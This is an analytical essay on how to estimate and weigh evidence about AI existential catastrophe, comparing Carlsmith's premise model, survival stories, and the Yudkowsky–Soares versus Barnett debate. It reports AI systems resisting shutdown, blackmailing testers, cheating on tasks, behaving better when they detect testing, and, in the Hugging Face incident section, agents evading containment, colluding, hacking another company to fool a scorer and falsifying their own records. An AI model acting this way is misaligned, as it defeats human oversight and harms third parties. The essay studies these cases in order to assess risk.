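1. People will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy. (65 per cent)
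2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them. (80 per cent)
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would seek it but still look attractive to use. (40 per cent)
4. Some systems will seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage. (65 per cent)
5. This will go on until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. (40 per cent)
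6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe. (95 per cent)

Multiplying the six gives

$$0.65 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all the premises. He called the estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. Modest changes can double a product like this, such as raising the two figures of 40 per cent to 57 per cent.

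The fifth premise shows why catastrophe need not be likely even if trouble is. Carlsmith thinks people might contain early failures, even serious ones, and respond with recalls, new laws or an international ban. But he adds that systems might improve too quickly for people to learn from each failure, or that cautious developers might lose out to reckless ones.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end. They ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive, and they find four main possibilities, which they call survival stories:

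- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems appear, but they have goals that keep them from destroying us.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that does have the goal of destroying us.

They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, so that disaster gets through only if the holes line up. To find the probability of doom, they take the chance that the first layer fails, multiply it by the chance that the second fails if the first has failed, and so on through all four. They give several sets of estimates:

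| Estimator | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues argue that the strong optimist's confidence is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5 per cent. Someone who thinks the chance of a plateau, of either kind, is at most 80 per cent can put the risk below 5 per cent only if she is at least 75 per cent confident that alignment or oversight will save us if there is no plateau.

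The pessimist thinks doom 6,561 times as likely as the strong optimist does. The paper mistakenly presents this as a difference in their chances of *survival*, but the strong optimist's chance is only about three times the pessimist's. It also gives the risk as 24 per cent when each layer works a quarter of the time, although $0.75^4$ is 32 per cent. These slips don't affect the main argument, but they illustrate why Ord and colleagues treat the calculations as a separate source of error.

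### What the framing changes

In theory, the framing doesn't change the result, because both methods multiply the chances of things that must all go wrong for catastrophe to happen. Carlsmith's six premises could be rewritten as six ways to survive, with chances of 35, 20, 60, 35, 60 and 5 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe would still be 5 per cent.

In practice, the choice between estimating the chance of catastrophe directly and estimating the chance of survival affects which possibilities get left out. Carlsmith's product omits any catastrophe that doesn't satisfy his six premises, so it tends to be too low. An estimate based on the four survival stories treats every other future as a catastrophe, so it tends to be too high. Vredenburgh, in a reply to Cappelen and colleagues, observes that they reverse the usual starting point by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity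 and then looking for ways it might not.

The number of steps also affects the estimate if people fall back on middling figures when they are unsure. Someone who answers "50 per cent" to every question gets a risk of 6.25 per cent from four survival stories, but only 1.6 per cent from six premises.

The two estimates also cover different periods. Carlsmith stops at 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years. The longer period helps to explain why Cappelen and colleagues doubt oversight. Even if people supervised dangerous systems so well that the chance of a fatal failure was one in a thousand each year, the chance of avoiding one for 2,000 years would be about 14 per cent. The definitions of catastrophe differ as well. Cappelen and colleagues include the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives, but not a future in which AI governs and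 leaves people a good deal of personal freedom.

### Layers that fail together

Multiplying the four failure rates is correct only if each one is the chance of failure *after* the earlier layers have failed. This is easy to forget, because the layers may share a weakness. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is easy to manage, in which case each layer works 80 per cent of the time, and an even chance that it is hard, in which case each works 20 per cent of the time. Someone who considers the layers separately will give each a 50 per cent chance and arrive at a risk of 6.25 per cent. The right answer is

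$$0.5 \times 0.2^4 + 0.5 \times 0.8^4 \approx 0.21$$

The risk is more than three times as high because each failure is evidence that we live in the hard world. The first layer has a 50 per cent chance of failing. If it fails, the second has a 68 per cent chance of failing. The chance rises to 76 per cent for the third layer and 79 per cent for the fourth, if all the layers before them have failed.

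Cappelen and colleagues ask for conditional probabilities, so their formula is right, but it is less clear whether their sample estimates are conditional. The moderate optimist gives each layer a 50 per cent chance of working however many others have failed, which makes sense only if those failures are no evidence about the next layer. The paper calls the challenges to the four stories structurally independent, but it later accepts that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. For example, a system in conflict with humanity is both badly aligned and harder to control.

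Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, also argues that the relations between the layers make doom more probable than it first appears, for someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another. A product of four numbers also leaves out uncertainty about our options and about which possible states of the world to consider, which he says affects any such estimate.

### An upper bound and a lower bound

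The philosopher Leonard Dung proposed using both methods together. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, argues that survival stories give an upper bound on the risk, because a forecaster may miss ways to survive. Arguments for catastrophe give a lower bound, because she may miss ways to be destroyed. If the lower bound comes out above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. Carlsmith's revised figure and the strong optimist's 0.01 per cent conflict in this way, since a 10 per cent risk by 2070 can't shrink when we consider a longer period. (This assumes that they use a similar definition of catastrophe.)

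Dung's example of a neglected survival story is a world with many powerful AI systems, most of them indifferent to us, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Much the same thing has so far kept any single person from destroying humanity. Dung thinks that adding a category for "all other ways to survive" wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the probability of a category without some idea of what it contains.

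In their response, Cappelen and colleagues agree that they found only an upper bound on the risk and are happy to add Dung's scenario as a fifth story. If it had a 20 per cent chance of saving us when the other four had failed, the moderate optimist's risk would fall from 6.25 per cent to 5 per cent. But they doubt they overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the obvious reasons he might not, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. Other reasons are possible, but it would be strange if one of them kept him away.

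The comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because we know why people miss parties from having seen it happen many times. Nobody has seen a civilisation deal with superintelligence, so we have no comparable grounds for thinking that the list of survival stories is nearly complete.

Cappelen and colleagues also offer a simple model of a world with many AI systems, each with a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. With only one system, humanity would have a 50 per cent chance of surviving. With many, about half would be aligned, and if the systems bargained peacefully, humanity could survive with about half the world's resources. They acknowledge that the model doesn't allow for war or for misaligned systems being stronger. The model also assumes that whether one system is aligned is independent of whether the others are. If developers all used the same faulty training method, having many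 systems might be no safer than having one.

Other critics dispute the figures for particular layers. In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc argues that conflicting goals don't have to lead to destruction. Countries have conflicting goals and seek power, but we don't usually infer from this alone that they will destroy humanity. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but he doesn't need to seek them without limit. Cappelen and colleagues answer that countries deter each other because their strength is comparable, whereas we might have no way to deter a superintelligence. They add that they never claimed alignment was extremely unlikely to succeed.

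This dispute matters because changing the probability for one layer changes the whole product. If Svarc's points led the moderate optimist to raise her estimate for alignment from 50 to 90 per cent, her figure for doom would fall to 1.25 per cent. But they might not justify such a large change, because they only undercut an argument for conflict.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that dividing a forecast into stages often makes an event look much less likely than it is, and he calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples is Nate Silver's analysis of Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination, which listed six stages Trump had to get through. A 50 per cent chance at each stage gives an overall chance of less than 2 per cent, but Trump won.

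Jeff Kaufman, whose own estimate Yudkowsky had attacked, quotes Yudkowsky's three complaints in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). First, people don't update enough on the earlier stages. A forecaster who imagines Trump winning the first four stages should conclude that she had badly misjudged either him or the voters, and become much more confident about the fifth. Second, the outcome may be reachable by routes that skip some stages. Third, people are reluctant to assign extreme probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make the final probability as small as she likes.

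Kaufman had estimated the chance that people of the future would revive someone frozen after death by scanning the brain and simulating it on a computer. He replied that he had used conditional probabilities and could think of no other route likely enough to matter. He admitted that it is hard to fully imagine how surprised one would be by the later steps, and that his first version gave too much weight to "other" ways to fail. He still recommends the method. Businesses routinely estimate how many people will complete each step towards a purchase, and in his view this works much better than guessing the final figure. However, businesses can count the customers who reach each step, and nobody has such counts for civilisations that build superintelligence.

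The multiplication rule is a theorem of probability, so Yudkowsky objects to the numbers and stages people put into it. His objections apply to optimistic and pessimistic forecasts alike. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a parody in which humanity has to survive superintelligence in every year of the coming century. If each year sounds 99 per cent safe, the risk of extinction is 63 per cent. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the related error of inflating a probability by listing many alternative routes to the outcome. Ten independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each make the outcome 40 per cent likely.

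Harms was criticising a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by a philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog. The reviewer gave humanity five chances to escape:

- a 10 per cent chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents
- 70 per cent that ordinary training makes them safe enough
- 70 per cent that better methods do so if ordinary training fails
- 60 per cent that a near miss leads people to shut the systems down
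- 20 per cent that the systems can't defeat us anyway

Multiplying the failure rates gives

$$0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 \approx 0.026$$

These are survival stories, and yet the result is about half of Carlsmith's first estimate, so starting from survival doesn't guarantee a gloomy answer.

Harms objects that the reviewer relies on a general sense that each step is uncertain instead of imagining in detail a world where the earlier defences have failed. He also points to routes to catastrophe that the stages omit, such as people deliberately using a well-behaved system to build a weapon, which the reviewer had counted separately at 8 per cent. The reviewer replies that he did condition on the earlier failures, and that they don't make later failures nearly certain in the way that Trump's early victories did his later ones.

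The reviewer is right that earlier failures don't make later ones nearly certain, but they may still make them considerably more likely. If ordinary training had failed, that would suggest the problem was harder than he thought, and better methods might then have a 40 per cent chance of working instead of 70 per cent. If the near misses were also only 40 per cent likely to lead to a shutdown, his estimate would triple to about 8 per cent. Neither change is extreme, though the reviewer could reject both. His optimism depends heavily on figures for situations that are very hard to imagine properly.

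### Arguing for a claim and for confidence in it

The same reviewer complained that Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't justified their near-certainty. Harms replies that this misunderstands the purpose of their book. He says it argues that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with modern methods, not that readers should be more than 90 per cent sure of this. He even thinks a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares is making a mistake, because nobody should become extremely confident about a controversial subject after reading one short book.

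An author can argue that catastrophe follows from certain premises without knowing how probable readers find those premises, or what they would believe if the argument failed. By the formula for soundness, a reader who thinks the book's argument is as likely to be sound as not, and who would otherwise put the risk at 10 per cent, should put it at about 55 per cent if superintelligence is built with modern methods. She can hold that estimate without having refuted the book or missed its point.

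Harms attributes the authors' greater confidence to years of looking for solutions and not finding any. That experience may be good evidence for them, but readers can't inspect it as they can an argument, and other specialists have studied the same problem and remained more hopeful. Harms also notes that the authors describe their title claim as "an easy call". That is a statement about how confident one should be, so it is fair to ask them to defend it.

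## What evidence would defeat the argument

Readers can examine how existing AI systems behave, though not the years of failed attempts that made Yudkowsky and Soares so confident. But people who have examined the same AI behaviour disagree about whether it supports the argument, counts against it or is irrelevant.

### Rebutting and undercutting evidence about AI

The best evidence against the argument would be that systems continued to have the goals their makers intended as capability grew. If each generation of systems could plan further ahead and do more without supervision than the last, and developers still found no increase in misconduct, even when a system could gain from it and had no sign of being watched, that would be a reason to expect good behaviour from the next generation. A single well-behaved system would be much weaker evidence, because the argument is about a level of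 capability that no system has reached.

Undercutting evidence would show that training selects goals more narrowly than the argument assumes. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that it does. They think gradient descent resembles learning in the human brain more than it resembles evolution, because gradient descent and human learning both directly change the connections that produce behaviour. Human learning can produce predictable values. For example, if everyone in a culture considers it immoral to lend money at interest, we can predict that a child who grows up there will think so too.

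In a passage-by-passage reply to the essay on an online forum, S.K. objects that the same prediction fails for extramarital sex. Medieval merchants, too, lived among people who condemned interest, but they charged it anyway and disguised it as profit on currency exchange. Upbringing seems to predict what people will call wrong better than it predicts what they will do when they can gain by it, and the argument for catastrophe is about what a system would do.

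In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith questions a later step in the argument. He allows that AI systems may have motives quite unlike ours, but suggests they might still be reliable enough for practical use, even in situations their training didn't cover. If he is right, evidence that a system's drives are strange is not by itself evidence that it would harm anyone. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that relying on such systems might work, but he still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to count on strange, smarter-than-human systems to turn down chances of gaining power.

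### What would change the proponents' minds

In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish an AI that deeply wants to help from one with odder drives that happen to produce helpful behaviour under ordinary conditions. Both would be pleasant to most users most of the time, so Yudkowsky and Soares look at what AI systems do in strange or high-pressure situations. This implies that the theory of odd drives should lose support if systems behave well in those situations too, however hard people press them.

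Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how much good behaviour would be enough. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, can switch between personas. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the same website, they also want to know which drives control the choice of persona, which is harder to observe. A long record of one friendly persona wouldn't answer that. Someone would have to understand how the model works internally, and they think nobody understands that well.

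S.K. is more definite. To reject the argument, a critic would have to show that extremely powerful AI is impossible, that people can align it by testing weaker systems, or that alignment carries over easily from one system to another. Any of these would defeat the argument, but they come close to just saying that a premise is false. A critic also needs to know which experiments on today's systems would make these claims more likely to be true.

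An older article on Arbital, a website to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, contains a sharper prediction: we should expect an AI, by default, to look for ways to prevent its own shutdown once it understands that it is an AI, that it runs on a computer and that it can do nothing after being shut down. Critics point out that the chatbots of 2025 seemed to understand all of this, but nobody expected them to hack into their makers' servers when a newer model replaced them. Defenders answer that a system that understood its situation this well would also realise that the attempt would fail.

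This answer adds a condition to the prediction after it seemed to have failed, as the runner did with her four-minute mile. But people can check the condition independently, by testing whether a system can escape. A defender who relies on this answer should expect escape attempts to become more common as systems become able to succeed.

### Six kinds of misbehaviour

Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding an unfalsifiable theory. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an actual unfriendly superintelligence, but they want the theory to make testable predictions about earlier systems. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares didn't predict language models or how easy it would be to make such capable systems friendly, yet have always maintained that the new evidence was compatible with what they had said.

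Some defenders reply that a valid argument about the future doesn't need experiments. The physicists who calculated in 1945 whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere had no burning atmosphere to study, but they used nuclear physics that laboratories had tested. Barnett and colleagues are asking for that kind of support.

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some. Their website lists six kinds of behaviour that developers did not intend:

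- In tests, an early version of Claude Opus 4, a model from the company Anthropic, resorted to blackmail, tried to write self-copying malware and left itself secret notes.
- In a scenario that Anthropic invented, nine out of ten models from several companies were willing, or acted as if they were willing, to kill a person to avoid an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming tasks. One user reported that it apologised when he caught it and then cheated again where it was harder to spot.
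- Grok, a model from the company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT began to flatter its users excessively after an update.
- Chatbots encouraged some users' delusions, and some of these users became psychotic or suicidal.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this is just what we would expect if AI systems had "alien drives". They emphasize the delusions. When asked, ChatGPT answers that encouraging a psychotic person's beliefs is harmful, but in a long conversation it encourages them anyway. They take this as early evidence that an AI can know what friendly behaviour is without behaving that way.

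Barnett and colleagues argue that the listed examples fit a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives, because Hitler was a human being and people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. The examples are also rare. Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares should accept superintelligent machines that are morally similar to people, since Yudkowsky and Soares favour making people more intelligent.

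S.K. answers that hardly any human would start to play Hitler because an employer told them not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, which is roughly what Grok's instructions reportedly said. Even if AI systems had human drives, S.K. suggests, aligning the systems might be no easier than it would have been to stop Germans from embracing Nazism.

Whether these behaviours are human or alien may be impossible to settle, because neither side said beforehand what would count as either. Language models learn from human writing, so their misconduct will tend to look human whatever causes it. The answer also matters less than the dispute suggests, because a very capable system with an ordinary human appetite for power could do terrible harm, while one with a baffling fondness for spirals might do none.

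The cause of a particular piece of misconduct can be more informative. In 2025 the testing group Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down, and noted that Omohundro had predicted such resistance. Neel Nanda and other researchers at Google DeepMind then read the models' written reasoning, which was that they couldn't finish their set of maths problems if the computer shut down. When the researchers told the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the problems, the resistance disappeared. A defender of Palisade's work replied that some models in its experiments still resisted after explicit instructions to allow the shutdown, and that making the problems harder made almost no difference.

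Nanda's explanation weakens the case that the sabotage shows a deep attachment to survival. It doesn't refute Omohundro, because his chess robot also resists the off switch only to finish what it is doing. It is reassuring that a sentence of instructions could override that reason, but how reassuring depends on who is right about the cases in which instructions didn't work.

### Evidence has to be able to count both ways

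Probability theory sets a limit on how anyone can use such observations. Let $H$ be the theory that training produces dangerous drives, and let $E$ be the observation of misconduct in some test. Then

$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \neg E)\,P(\neg E)$$

A person's credence before the test is an average of the two credences she might have after it, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. An average can't be lower than both numbers being averaged. So if seeing misconduct would raise her credence in the theory, seeing none must lower it.

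Suppose she starts at 50 per cent and thinks that the test would reveal misconduct with a probability of 80 per cent if the theory is true and 50 per cent if it is false. If she sees misconduct, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.62$$

If she sees none, it gives

$$P(H \mid \neg E) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.29$$

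She expected misconduct with a probability of 65 per cent, so the average of her two possible updated estimates is $0.65 \times 0.62 + 0.35 \times 0.29$, which equals her original 50 per cent apart from rounding. If she had thought misconduct 50 per cent likely either way, neither result would have changed her estimate.

The two shifts needn't be the same size. Here are some other invented figures, all for a person who starts at 50 per cent:

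| Chance of misconduct if the theory is true | If it is false | Credence after misconduct | Credence after none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 62% | 29% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 1% | 83% | 49% |
| 99% | 50% | 66% | 2% |

Yudkowsky and Soares treat misconduct as good evidence for their theory and friendly behaviour as weak evidence against it. These judgments are consistent for someone who expected misconduct to be rare at this stage even if the theory is true, as in the row with 5 and 1 per cent, though critics sometimes call them contradictory. But someone who claimed that the theory made misconduct almost certain by now should have been ready to abandon it if none had appeared.

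Weak evidence can also add up. With the same 5 and 1 per cent, a hundred independent tests without any misconduct would lower a probability of 50 per cent to less than 2 per cent. But the tests may not be independent. Yudkowsky and Soares think chatbots seem friendly because companies train them over and over until they do. If that one cause explains all hundred results, the other ninety-nine add very little to the first.

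Barnett and colleagues reply by comparing a friendly AI to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. She might be generous, or she might be planning to poison everyone. Many goals could lead someone to share food, and perhaps most of the possible ones aren't generous, but it would be silly to suspect her without specific evidence of a plot. They think suspicion of the AI is just as groundless.

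The colleague's cookies are poor evidence of generosity, because a poisoner would bring them too. We trust the colleague because we already know that very few people poison their colleagues. We have no such experience of superintelligent machines. The story shows that a person needs a starting probability before she can interpret friendly behaviour, but not what that probability should be for an AI.

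The results also depend on how hard people look. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Claude features in so many of their examples because Anthropic is the only company that sets up the relevant laboratory tests. Suppose researchers test a model in 10,000 contrived situations, and that on average it would misbehave in about ten of them if the theory is false and about fifty if it is true. They would almost certainly find some misconduct either way, so they would learn a great deal from the number of cases but almost nothing from a single striking example.

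### Would a capable system hide its aims?

Bostrom's treacherous turn is one objection to counting good behaviour as evidence against the argument, because a system that was only waiting for a chance to turn against humans would behave well too.

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar John Danaher finds the same move in the philosophy of religion. Some philosophers argue against the existence of God from suffering that appears pointless, such as that of a deer dying unseen in a forest fire. They say a perfectly good and powerful God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it, and this suffering doesn't seem to serve one, so it probably doesn't. Sceptical theists reply that humans know too little to judge, because God might have reasons beyond our understanding.

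In both debates, a critic infers how things are from how they seem, and a defender blocks the inference by appealing to a mind far superior to ours. Danaher notes some differences. For instance, God is supposed to have made the whole universe, so everything in it might be evidence of his intentions, whereas we would know a superintelligence only from its behaviour in a few artificial tests.

Suppose a sceptical theist walking in the woods finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. If she can't tell which suffering serves a greater good, she seems to have no grounds for deciding whether to help. Of course she should help, so critics conclude that something is wrong with sceptical theism.

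Danaher sees two opposite lessons for AI. One is to reject the treacherous turn as absurd. Bostrom allows that an AI might fail tests on purpose to hide its abilities. For all we know, then, Watson, the IBM program that won a television quiz, was already hiding its abilities and waiting to act. Danaher likens this doubt to David Hume's point that past sunrises can't prove there will be another. We sensibly ignore Hume's doubt in everyday life, and perhaps we should ignore Bostrom's too and carry on with cautious testing.

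The other lesson is that Bostrom isn't worried enough. If we really can't learn a system's intentions from its behaviour, we should shut down all AI research and hope that no existing system has begun to deceive us. The benefits of AI wouldn't justify continuing, since we couldn't know whether a system that was helping us now would be good for us in the long run. Danaher doesn't choose between the two lessons. He wants people in this debate to decide how plausible a scenario has to be before they take it seriously.

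The comparison with Hume is a little unfair to Bostrom. Nobody has suggested why the sun would stop rising, but a system with bad goals and a good understanding of its situation would have an obvious reason to pass its tests. Still, this gives us no reason to think that its goals are bad. The treacherous turn makes good behaviour about equally likely whether the system is safe or dangerous, as in the table row with 50 and 50 per cent, so good behaviour stops being evidence of safety without becoming evidence of danger. Someone who thought a system 10 per cent likely to be dangerous should not become more suspicious merely because it has behaved well.

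How much good behaviour counts as evidence also depends on how well the system could hide misconduct. In 2025 researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models can recognise when someone is testing them and scheme less when they do, which makes a clean test result less informative. But people keep catching AI systems in misconduct, which suggests that many of them are bad at hiding it. If systems that misbehave usually get caught, a clean record from an equally capable system is evidence that it is better behaved. A proponent therefore can't count every exposed system as proof of bad goals while also dismissing every clean record as skilful deception.

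### Only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that people will get only one try is a second reason to discount good behaviour. Engineers can test their methods only before an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, but the methods have to work once it is.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line between before and after will be sharp. They point out that engineers made cars, planes and electricity safer by releasing successive versions and fixing the problems that appeared, and they see no reason why AI should be different unless it becomes all-powerful overnight. Microsoft is already too strong for anyone to switch off like a tool, but it couldn't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, in which people can still observe and correct problems. Similarly, they argue that if genetic engineering made each generation a little more intelligent, it might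 eventually produce people who could defeat everyone else, but there would have been many chances to change course along the way.

In an appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the suggestion that AI might improve slowly with a story about enslaved dragons. In the story, the dragons will join together and kill their owners once they mature, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues answer that nobody knows how dragons respond to training, because dragons don't exist, whereas OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. OpenAI achieved this by releasing models and fixing problems as they arose, without any general solution to alignment.

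S.K. objects that problems can grow without anyone noticing. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast, a company improves its systems step by step but loses the ability to read their reasoning. It therefore overlooks the bad goals of one generation and discovers them only when the next has become hostile. The story isn't evidence, but it illustrates how gradual development could fail to prevent catastrophe. The extra time helps only if people can see what is going wrong and find remedies that also work on stronger systems.

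"One try" can mean two things. The first is that if anyone ever builds a system that could defeat humanity, there has to be a first one, even if development is gradual. The second, much stronger claim is that nothing people learn from weaker systems will apply to it. A new aircraft has only one first flight too, but by then engineers have learned a lot from wind tunnels and earlier aircraft.

Suppose that an alignment method has worked on many generations of AI, so that we are 95 per cent sure it will work on the next one if that one is similar in the ways that matter. Suppose there is also a 30 per cent chance that the first system able to defeat us is different in some important way, in which case the method has only a 20 per cent chance of working. Our confidence should then be

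$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.725$$

The untested step keeps us well below 95 per cent, but the earlier successes still count for a lot.

Yudkowsky and Soares warn that lessons from language models may not carry over to superintelligence, because a superintelligence might redesign itself or work in a completely new way. If nothing carries over, then neither the good behaviour of today's models nor the six kinds of misbehaviour bear on how a superintelligence would act. A proponent who makes this stronger claim therefore can't cite the misbehaviour as evidence.

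### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the break-in happened during internal tests of the agents' hacking skills, and that the agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. The agents were running with reduced safeguards. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know its agents were doing it.

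OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents had done and why. METR (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, found a way to exchange messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes what followed. The agents soon found a general way to cheat on their tasks, but thought the automatic scorer might disqualify them for it. They then spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and some gave up their own chances of success to gather information for the others. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most commonly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

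The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. The investigators found deliberately false output in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, though the attempts they saw were small and easy to notice. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

Many people who had worried about AI saw the incident as a prediction come true. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes it as something that had obviously been about to happen. Longer Ramblings' *We have been warned* asks sceptics whether this is finally enough evidence that AI systems are inclined to misbehave, and recalls that Anthropic's model Mythos had published details of its own escape from a test environment without being asked. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that the agents' communication and selflessness had made him more worried about people losing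 a conflict with machines.

An essay that Barnett and colleagues had published eight months earlier gives critics a different way to read the incident, because it counted reward hacking among the most plausible risks from AI. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure, and the agents did this on an enormous scale. They were trying to pass a test, not to kill anyone, which is close to what their training had presumably rewarded, and the safeguards were weaker than usual. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, an online discussion of the report, quotes a passage showing that at least one agent refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious.

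The incident is good evidence for instrumental convergence, since the agents had a limited goal and still sought access, information and allies that nobody had given them. It also shows that AI systems will try to hide evidence when a check blocks them. It offers much less support for the claim that training produces strange final goals, because scoring well is not a strange goal.

Critics who thought that models were becoming steadily more controllable should still lower their confidence in that trend, since they would hardly have expected hundreds of models to join an attack on another company. They needn't lower it very far for one incident under unusual conditions, but this one may not be isolated. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.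 To turn these into a rate, we would also need to know how often agents had similar opportunities and didn't take them.

People also disagree about what the response shows. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open security tools. An optimist could cite this as an example of people learning from a failure while there is still time, but Platformer regards the alliance mainly as a lobbying effort.

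METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst of them, to find out what motivated the behaviour and how training produced those motives. The Hugging Face case shows why this is useful. The first reports were that the agents had broken in to steal the answers to their test, and it took an investigation to show that most of them were after something else. But OpenAI limited the investigators to one week in July and to the agents' behaviour, so they did not assess the company's safeguards or its plans to prevent a repeat.

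Those plans will provide a further test. Suppose OpenAI finds that it rewarded high scores too bluntly and changes its training. If the cheating then disappears and doesn't return in more capable models, even when nothing indicates that anyone is checking, that would support Barnett and colleagues' view that developers can fix such problems as they arise. If it returns in forms that are harder to detect, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares.

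Both sides would need to state their expectations in advance, because the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts often remember giving what happened a higher probability than they actually did. Before the next model is ready, an advocate and a critic could agree on a set of tests and each write down how often they expect it to cheat, how often they expect it to try to hide the cheating from people, and what result would change their minds.

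## Who has to prove what

People who agree about what the evidence shows may still disagree about whether it is enough, because they want it to justify different things. Suppose a man arrives at a hospital with chest pain, and 2 per cent of patients like him turn out to be having a heart attack. That is enough for a doctor to order a blood test, but not enough to believe he is having a heart attack, and nowhere near enough to open his chest.

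An argument that catastrophe is the default outcome can be strong enough to justify investigating the risk, believing catastrophe is likely, or adopting a costly policy to prevent it.

How probable a danger has to be before someone should act on it depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let $F$ be the cost of acting on a false alarm, and $M$ the net cost of failing to act when the danger is real. If the probability of danger is $p$, acting is better on average when $pM$ is greater than $(1-p)F$, which is the same as

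$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a false alarm is as bad as missing a real danger, the danger has to be more than 50 per cent likely to justify acting. If missing it is 99 times as bad, anything over 1 per cent is enough. The threshold for ordering a blood test is much lower than the threshold for operating, because an unnecessary test does very little harm and an unnecessary operation might kill the patient.

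The formula applies to actions, not beliefs, so a costly policy doesn't always need more evidence than a belief does. Homeowners buy fire insurance without believing their houses will burn down.

### Answering a different claim

Chalmers mainly wanted people to take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, so replying that one is unlikely doesn't answer him. Advocates can make the opposite mistake and prove too little. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop progress towards superintelligence, and persuading people that the danger deserves study doesn't give them enough reason to support that treaty.

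In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and deal with the harm AI was already doing. The philosopher Huw Price objected that they had dismissed a risk they lacked the expertise to rule out. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) claims only that the possibility of an AI catastrophe deserves serious attention and that people can study it alongside present harms. He says he isn't taking a side on whether AI will cause one.

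But the editorial didn't rest mainly on a claim that catastrophe is improbable. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it as part of the Distraction Argument: talk of existential risk attracts investment to AI and lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, which draws attention away from present harms. This objection applies even to investigating the risk, because it claims that investigation does more harm than it seems to. But it needs evidence, and Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of doom had caused the rise in investment. They think it more likely that ChatGPT's success attracted the money, and that the faster progress then made people worry.

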